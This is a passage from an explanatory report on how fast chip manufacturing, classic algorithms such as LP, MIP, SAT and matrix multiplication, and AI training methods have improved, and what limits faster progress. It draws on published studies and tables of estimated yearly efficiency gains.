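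Other chipmakers are taking longer, for economic reasons. By September 2026, four customers were running ten High NA machines. Huang (2026) argued in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends on whether chipmakers can justify the added cost. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use the machines in production from 2028. TSMC, which had questioned the price, has chosen to start in 2030. Faster research at ASML would not bring TSMC's date forward unless it also made the machines cheaper or more productive.

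### Shorter developments

A lack of equipment delayed some ideas even when the industry was small. Jean Hoerni thought of the planar transistor, the basis of the integrated circuit, in the early days of Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore, who worked there, recalled that it went untried for a couple of years because it needed four precisely aligned masks and the company's camera had only three lenses. The engineers also had to get an older type of transistor into production first. Fairchild introduced the planar transistor in 1959. A larger staff could have built a better camera sooner, so the delay was due at least partly to a shortage of people.

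The FinFET is a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, so the gate, which switches the current, can control the channel from several sides. Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi described a transistor of this shape in 1989, and Intel released the first processors with such transistors in 2012. As with EUV, the change took less work than the 23-year gap suggests, because flat transistors kept improving for most of that time and manufacturers had little reason to switch to a shape that was harder to make.

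There is also direct evidence that companies can shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology when they try. The industry used to introduce a new generation about every three years. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, says that once companies recognised this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors. Competition thus cut the time by a third, while the companies' research grew by a much larger factor.

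Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, took much less time. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. It started an urgent project, and *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team designed, checked, built and installed the chip in 15 months. The TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of the time.

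The paper has 76 authors, 75 of whom worked on the TPU. If all 75 had worked on it full-time throughout, the project would have taken 94 person-years. This estimate is rough, because many probably worked on it for only part of the time and the list leaves out people at the manufacturer.

The team saved time by avoiding anything that depended on new equipment. It used an established 28nm manufacturing process, put the chip on a card that fitted into existing servers, and left out features that would have taken longer to design. With more than 15 months, the team could have given the chip faster memory while using the same manufacturing process. Jouppi and colleagues later calculated that this change alone would have made the chip about two to three times as fast, depending on how they averaged the results across applications. Engineering time was clearly a limit here, and faster engineers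 could have delivered a better chip in 15 months or the same chip sooner.

### From finished design to data centre

Once engineers have finished a design, other companies usually make the masks, process the wafers, cut them into chips and package the chips with their electrical connections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2021 that processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing took about six more weeks. Newer generations are unlikely to be much quicker to make, since their chips tend to have more layers. Once it had tested its first TPU, Google needed only 22 days to get the chips running applications in its data centres.

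If the TPU's wafers and packaging took the average times, design, verification and masks took the remaining ten months or so.

| Stage | Approximate time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | Most of ten months for the first TPU | Thinking and computer simulation |
| Masks | Usually weeks | Machine time |
| Wafer processing | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced chips | Physical processes and waiting for machines |
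| Packaging and testing | 6 weeks | Physical processes and machine time |
| Installation | 22 days for the first TPU | Physical work and software |
| New factory, if needed | 20–38 months | Building work, permits and delivery of machines |

Researchers who needed no time to think could therefore have cut the TPU project from 15 months to about five, plus the time for masks. For an advanced chip, the same stages take nearly seven months. A design mistake can add months because the manufacturer may have to make new masks and process new wafers. Better verification prevents some of these repeats, so more thinking can reduce the time spent on manufacturing.

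Wafer processing time is also partly flexible. Wafers spend some of it waiting for a free machine, and a factory can rush a few urgent ones through by delaying others. New equipment can remove steps. VerWey reports ASML's estimate that a 7nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV light, compared with 34 with the older type of light.

The same waits slow research on new manufacturing processes. At 14 to 20 weeks per pass, a two-year generation allows only five to seven complete passes in sequence. Engineers compensate by running many variants at once and testing single steps separately. More researchers can run more variants, and better researchers can choose more informative tests, but a complete pass still takes months. In the Jones law, this delay keeps λ below 1 for a sudden increase in research.

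New factories take the longest. Semiconductor Digest reports that one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20 months from permits and design to the first wafers, compared with 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. American construction also costs about twice as much, although the machines cost about the same. Physical limits don't explain the difference in time, so better organisation, experienced builders and simpler permits could save well over a year. Even at the Taiwanese speed, a new chip that needed a new plant would take more than two years from finished design to use.

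The plant also has to get its machines. An EUV machine has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers and ships in 40 containers. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise its output from 40 to about 60 a year, and the head of its EUV factory told Hofman that the main difficulty was suppliers' capacity. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. By September 2026 ASML had sold nearly all the standard EUV machines it could make through 2027, so a chipmaker that ordered one then would probably have to wait until 2028.

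## Algorithmic progress in older fields of computing

Programmers can copy a better algorithm to existing computers almost as soon as they have written it, without building a new factory, so machine researchers who worked on algorithms would avoid most of the delays in chip making. But it is hard to tell how much algorithms have improved in the past, because computers were improving at the same time and users who replaced both noticed only the combined effect.

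### Old programs on new computers

The clearest measurements of algorithmic progress come from linear programming, a way to find the best plan within fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of fuels a refinery can make from its crude oil. The costs and limits must be linear, so making twice as much uses twice as much of everything. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problems much harder to solve. Companies have sold solvers, the programs that handle these problems, since the 1980s, and some old versions still run.

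Researchers measure the speedup from hardware by running an old solver on both an old computer and a new one. They measure the speedup from software by running the old solver and a new solver on the same computer. The total speedup is the product of the two.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran 33 linear problems with the same old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor. The modern computer was 21 times as fast on average, ranging from 16 to 47 times on individual problems. They also compared old and new solvers on the modern computer, using the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. On problems that both generations solved within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast for linear problems and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer ones. Multiplying these by a hardware gain of about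 20 gives total gains of about 180 for linear problems and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones.

One of their mixed-integer problems, called qiu, shows how the hardware and software gains combine. The old solver on the old computer took 1,393 seconds and the new solver on the new computer took 1.49 seconds, which is 935 times as fast. If the new computer was 20 times as fast on this problem, the old solver would have needed about 70 seconds on it, so the new solver was about 47 times as fast as the old one. Solvers divide a mixed-integer problem into smaller cases and rule most of them out. The new solver examined 4,434 cases instead of 36,452, and on these figures it also handled each case nearly six times as fast. The factor of 20 is only an average, so the split for qiu could be different. A hardware gain of 16 would imply a software gain of 58, and a hardware gain of 47 would imply a software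 gain of 20.

The speedup was far smaller or far larger on other problems. On one, the total speedup was 33, so software contributed less than a factor of two. Another took 32 hours with the old solver and computer but under three seconds with the new ones, because the new solver did not have to divide the problem into cases. Software contributed a factor of roughly 2,200 to that speedup.

The test does not perfectly separate gains in software from gains in hardware. The new solvers could use all eight cores of the modern processor, while most of the old programs could use only one. The test counts this advantage as a gain in software, although it would not exist on a single-core computer.

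### Speedups and unsolved problems

Robert Bixby, who later headed the solver company Gurobi, made several of the early comparisons using CPLEX, an older commercial solver. He found that computers and linear programming algorithms each became about a thousand times as fast between 1987 and 2001, so a problem that once took a year took less than 30 seconds. The table compares this with Koch and colleagues' own results and with other tests they summarise. Each yearly rate is an average over the period.

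| Test | Period | Software speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, CPLEX (Bixby) | 1987–2001 | about 1,000 | 64% |
| Linear, best solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX (Bixby and colleagues) | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX (Achterberg and Wunderling) | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Mixed-integer, best solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

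Progress in linear programming clearly slowed. Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical progress after 2001, and Grace cites figures from Bixby in which solving one type of linear problem sped up by a factor of 3,300 before 2004 but little between 2004 and 2011. The evidence of a slowdown in mixed-integer programming is weaker, because the tests used different problems and time limits.

Time limits can greatly change the measured speedup. In Lodi's test, the 2007 version of CPLEX was 68 times as fast as the 1991 version. Bixby tested the same range of versions, apparently on the same 1,852 problems, and Grace reports that speed roughly doubled every year, which would make a factor of about 65,000 over 16 years. The results probably differ because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within Lodi's limit of 30,000 seconds. A direct comparison counts an unsolved problem as taking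 30,000 seconds, even if the old solver would have needed a century. Bixby instead measured the speedup from each version to the next and multiplied these together.

Figures of this second kind have circulated widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a software speedup of 780,000 for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) points out that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show large gains, but that the time limits in Bixby's tests made the older solvers look better than they were.

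Koch and colleagues show how much a reported speedup can grow depending on the time limit and how unsolved problems are counted. On one set of 240 problems, they could have reported a 37-fold speedup with a one-hour limit, 335-fold with a 24-hour limit, or 8,125-fold by adding a heavy penalty for every unsolved problem. They preferred to report the 50-fold speedup separately from the number of newly solvable problems. For 149 of the 240 problems, no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. New solvers typically finished these in less than two minutes.

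Faster computers alone would have achieved little of this. Only 14 problems in the study took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a computer twelve times as fast would have brought only those under two hours.

### Software that needs new hardware

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, or showing that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. They gathered old computers from friends and colleagues, chose one from 1999 and compared it with one from 2019. On each computer, they ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

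| Average number solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. If a user could pick the best solver for each problem, both combinations would solve 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

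The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. This is partly because the number solved need not rise in proportion to speed. Some solvers also suited one computer much better than the other. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a competition in 2019, solved 195 on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was one of the causes.

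Some progress in software therefore depended on progress in hardware. Linear programming is another example. In 2020, according to Koch and colleagues, no leading solver used GPUs, which are designed for dense blocks of numbers rather than the tables of mostly zeros in these problems. Developers have since begun to use GPUs effectively (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). Epoch AI suggests that faster computers may also let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, a software feedback loop on fixed hardware would progress more slowly than past software gains imply.

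Fichte and colleagues also ran programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, which makes it easier to compare the methods separately from the skill of the programmers. On the new computer, the standard method of the early 1990s solved 45 problems with preprocessing, and the method that replaced it later that decade solved 104. The newer method records why a line of search failed so it can avoid similar dead ends. The best modern solver uses the same basic method but solved 195, so two decades of refinement and better programming nearly doubled the number.

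### Games, factoring and simulations

Grace's survey covers several fields without such controlled tests. She estimated that in most of them, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and hardware probably accounted for around half of this. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year, with hardware and algorithms again contributing roughly equally.

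The chess data show why the estimates are rough. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at about the same time as it added Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program. The top rating jumped, and the list alone could not show how much of the jump came from each change. Grace used the average gain of the listed programs, about 120 points, to estimate the hardware's effect.

She could not separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress in factoring (splitting a number into its prime factors). The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the computing time used to set a record had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990. The figures for physics simulations came from a report arguing for large-scale simulation, so they may overrepresent fast progress.

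Competitions are less open to this kind of selection because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. In SAT competitions, the time needed to solve practical and handcrafted problems fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. Solving times improved more than twice as fast for problems that had taken longer than 100 seconds as for those that had taken less than one second.

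Progress on a single problem can be even more uneven. In one comparison that Grace reproduces, nearly all the progress on a SAT problem came within two years. A 1994 solver took 311 seconds, a 1996 solver took 0.02 seconds and a 2008 solver took 0.03 seconds.

### The people who wrote the programs

Research effort is much less well documented. For linear programming and SAT, Epoch AI had to rely on the number of different authors publishing relevant papers and a single average growth rate for the software. Author counts leave out programmers who do not publish, and many leading solvers are commercial. Koch and colleagues could not find out exactly which features the companies had added.

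Academic projects give a rough idea of the work involved. *SCIP* (Pfetsch, 2022) dates the additions to the mixed-integer solver SCIP. Kati Wolter added one technique in March 2004 and Timo Berthold added another in January 2005, and the first public version appeared that September. One researcher could thus add a useful technique, but the whole solver took many people and many years. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) cites a 31-author report on a later version.

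Newcomers can catch up in less time than the first developers needed. Several Chinese companies have launched solvers since 2019, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some already rank among the best in benchmarks. These companies could presumably draw on decades of published methods.

The same borrowing makes small teams look more productive than they were. Individuals or pairs wrote many of the strongest Go programs in Grace's survey, and Robert Houdart alone developed Houdini, then the top-rated chess program. But Houdart credited much of Houdini's strength to ideas from open-source programs. He recalled that twenty years earlier, a programmer had to invent every part.

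Koch and colleagues also saw signs of diminishing returns, since each new idea helped a smaller share of problems. New releases still brought significant gains, partly because one technique can make another more effective. For example, when one step removes some variables from a problem, another may be able to remove more.

### Algorithms that leap and algorithms that stand still

In 2010 a US presidential advisory council wrote that in many areas algorithms had improved far more than processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the council's evidence came only from linear programming. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

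Sherry and Thompson measured how the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, n. One family of algorithms finds the consecutive stretch of numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first, from 1977, needed about n³ steps. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 they reached n. For a list of a million numbers, this cut the number of steps from about 10^18 to 10^6. Progress stopped there because any algorithm has to read the whole list.

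Larger problems benefit more from such changes:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Nearly half the algorithm families barely improved even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Many of the fastest-improving families started with algorithms whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size, until someone found a method that avoided this.

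A yearly rate also makes progress look smoother than it was. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, or about two a year since 1940 across all 113 families. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade. Perhaps they had already made the easy discoveries, or had turned to approximate methods. But some algorithms had already reached their mathematical limit, and even an unlimited number of machine researchers could not make further improvements of this kind to them.

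The survey leaves out most of the improvements that made solvers faster. The known exact methods for SAT and mixed-integer programming still take exponentially many steps in the worst case, so the 50-fold gain since 2001 would not count as an improvement by this measure.

An algorithm with a better worst case can be useless in practice. The ellipsoid method guarantees that the steps needed to solve a linear program will not grow exponentially, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of it has performed satisfactorily. Researchers got far better results from the simplex method, which offers no such guarantee. Cases like this seem uncommon among textbook algorithms. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps for 65% of their algorithm families, and the gains were nearly the same as the simplified formulas had suggested. They name matrix multiplication as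 an important exception.

### The limit on matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and much of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. For two n × n matrices, the school method needs n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in the answer, or n³ in total. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that two 2 × 2 matrices require eight multiplications, but instead found a way to do it with seven.

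The same trick works on a large matrix cut into four blocks, and again on the blocks within each block. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.81. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* calculates that two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns require 282 million multiplications this way instead of 1.07 billion.

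Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent to about 2.37. The computer scientist François Le Gall said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve to get a slightly better exponent from an existing approach. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, but nobody had proved that it had to be above 2.

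In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that matrix multiplication algorithms can come arbitrarily close to an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that none can go below it. OpenAI also published a version of the November proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean version covers methods that use no division, while the paper also allows division. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument for the lower limit in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The argument starts with networks that check lists for repeated items. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one smaller than the task allows.

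The exponent of a matrix multiplication algorithm describes how the number of steps grows for very large matrices and ignores constant factors, so a lower exponent does not necessarily make a program faster. For matrices with n rows, an algorithm that takes 1,000 × n^2.25 steps is slower than one that takes n^2.81 until n reaches about 230,000. The constants in the record algorithm of 1990 and its successors were so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program based on them. More modest discoveries can be easier to use. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. Applied repeatedly to blocks, this would save about 10% of the multiplications Strassen's method needs for matrices with 1,024 rows.

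The lower limit also leaves room for large improvements at practical sizes. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it is only about 3 million multiplications or divisions, roughly a ninety-fifth of the number Strassen's method uses. The limit applies only to exact methods that work for all matrices, so programmers can still save time by accepting approximate answers, exploiting matrices that are mostly zeros, or multiplying fewer matrices.

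An announcement quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026) indicates that the model worked on the lower limit after the release of the first result on 6 October, which would be about seven weeks. This is not directly comparable with the 57 years since Strassen's discovery, because mathematicians did not work on the exponent continuously and many of them were trying to lower it rather than prove a limit. The model could also build on what they had published. To estimate how much human work it replaced, one would need to know how long experts would have taken from the same starting point in October, and how much computation the model used.

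People still had work to do after the proof was finished. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the 111-page paper may contain another major result, on the size of the circuits needed to check a list for repeats. Researchers had been looking for such a result since the early 1970s, but OpenAI had not announced it. Lean has not fully checked this part, so specialists still have to reconstruct and verify the argument. Zamir, who found the text long and hard to follow, said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it.

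## How fast AI training methods have improved

Training a neural network has no definite end point, unlike running a solver, because the error usually keeps falling as developers add computation. Researchers therefore compare how much computation networks from successive years needed to reach the same performance. Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

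### Reaching a fixed accuracy

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the recent wave of interest in the field. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much computation each needed to match that accuracy. By 2019 the best one, EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and used half as much computation per pass.

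Small choices affected the measured gain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the later networks' weights changed during training, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient but had little effect on their final accuracy.

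The choice of target can matter far more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how long the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet took to halve, counting only a network's first guess. It took 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, and less than three weeks for 88%. Only the newest networks came close to 88%, so there was little history to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to fit one formula to networks of every accuracy.

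### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the single formula gave a halving time of about nine months for image recognition. They then adapted the formula to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, from the ones before it. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the size, the amount of training data and the loss (a measure of prediction error) on passages from Wikipedia or an older collection of English texts.

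They began with a known relationship between these quantities:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and a, b, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms as yearly growth in the effective size of the model and its data, replacing N with N·e^(mt) and D with D·e^(nt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate m + n.

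Ho and colleagues' best estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months. This means m + n = 0.99 a year, or a 2.7-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to annual gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. When they combined the ten formulas that predicted best, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also compared progress before and after various dates and found no strong evidence of a large acceleration.

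Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while the computation that developers used grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the 22,000-fold figure, because no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Researchers had also tended to adopt better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, so Ho and colleagues could not cleanly separate the two effects in the data.

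Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the estimates can also be wrong because the formula treats every laboratory as having the same algorithms in a given year. A company with unusually good algorithms may need less data to beat its rivals, and therefore use less. Because its model does well on little data, the fit underestimates how useful data is and attributes too much of the progress to the passing years. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes too little. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

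There is some evidence for the first case. The exponent q, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit but 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. Ho and colleagues' method divides by q, so Whitfill first roughly estimates that it overstates progress about ninefold. If the whole rate of 0.99 a year were nine times too high, efficiency would have grown by only 12% a year. But Whitfill notes that the two values of q could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the size of the models in their data.

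### Removing innovations one at a time

Such statistics do not identify which innovations produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which determines how far each weight moves, and the method of representing word order.

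Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer, gives 21.7, but all the changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for better data and other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, the total came to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

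Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they compared networks of different sizes. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. A transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. The researchers trained both types at sizes from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model could avoid and fitted a curve to the remaining loss, which fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is the training computation.

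An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with computation C. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it more than doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Ho and colleagues had estimated 7.2-fold, using a formula in which the transformer could lower the loss only by a fixed proportion. Transformers with older components improved with scale almost as fast as modern ones, so the modern components did not explain why transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

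A second innovation that depends on scale is a better way to divide additional computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI advised developers to use most of it for larger models. With ten times the computation, a developer following this advice would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The older advice came from small experiments, where the mistake wasted little computation, but the waste grew with scale.

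Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of 2023 models. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers brings a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction brings 3.7-fold, and the innovations that work equally well at any scale together bring 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 per year since 2012. Transformers account for 72% of the doublings and Chinchilla for 16%.

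These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which took three days on eight GPUs and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a large 2023 model. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers know far less about training LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the earlier advice. But in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two innovations that depend on scale accounted for most of the gain.

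### Why one yearly rate is not enough

Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas if an innovation saves more computation in larger training runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines a world where researchers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their models. Ho and colleagues' method would still record algorithmic progress every year, because each larger model would beat the LSTMs by a wider margin.

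The measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. But they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

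Laboratories with small budgets have also gained much less from the past decade of algorithms than those with large budgets. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold, less than ten years of Moore's law would bring. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates from this research of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

Ho and colleagues knew that efficiency might depend on scale. They tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. They could not tell from their data whether efficiency depends on scale, and experiments at larger scales would be the natural way to find out.

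This means that some growth in A came from spending more on training runs and not from researchers' work, so dividing all of g_A by the growth in research overstates the returns to research. It also suggests that AI systems working on a fixed stock of hardware would have to find innovations that bring gains without larger training runs.

### Estimates that include more

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what users notice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead. The researchers combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which a model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. They assumed that ability equals k·ln(C) + b, where C is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same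 family, because these shared a training method.

The average for three families of Meta's Llama models was k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only four models per family. Using k from the first Llama family alone gives a factor of five a year, the second gives four, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that gains are the same at every scale.

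Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Whitfill and two co-authors that the "entire stack" of training methods has improved by a factor of 3.5 a year. The stack includes post-training, the further training that can turn a text predictor into a model that solves problems step by step. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the estimate as a factor of three a year, with an interval of 2 to 40, but classes it as mostly about pretraining. Companies publish too little about the computation they use in post-training for anyone to measure its progress separately.

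Judging from several estimates, Anson Ho, who wrote that article in 2026 and worked on both studies that bear his name, gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One reason to go above the pretraining figures is that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. Ho also sees a reason to doubt a rate of 10 times a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

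The cost of using a trained model has also fallen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of the fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To exclude the effect of competition, they looked at models that anyone may download and run, whose prices should stay close to cost. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

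Byrnes argues that this threefold rate matches Ho and colleagues' threefold rate only by coincidence. He thinks much of the saving in running models comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model takes less computation to run, but developers have to train the large one first. Distillation can also distort estimates for training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train, not counting the larger model's own training.

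Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, including gains from more efficient use of hardware. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. This is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at full value should not count it again. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla, have brought less than a tenfold improvement in total, or about 30% a year.

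| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | Loss in language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 at 2023 scale | Loss in pretraining, without better data |
| Whitfill and co-authors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5 | All training, but mostly pretraining in practice |
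| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1–50) | Test scores, without distilled models |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | All training, including post-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Cost of using a model, after removing hardware gains |

The difference between 3 and 10 times a year is large enough to change conclusions about self-improvement. These figures correspond to continuous growth rates of 1.1 and 2.3 a year, so for the same growth in research, the higher one gives a value of r about twice as large.

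### The part that comes from better data

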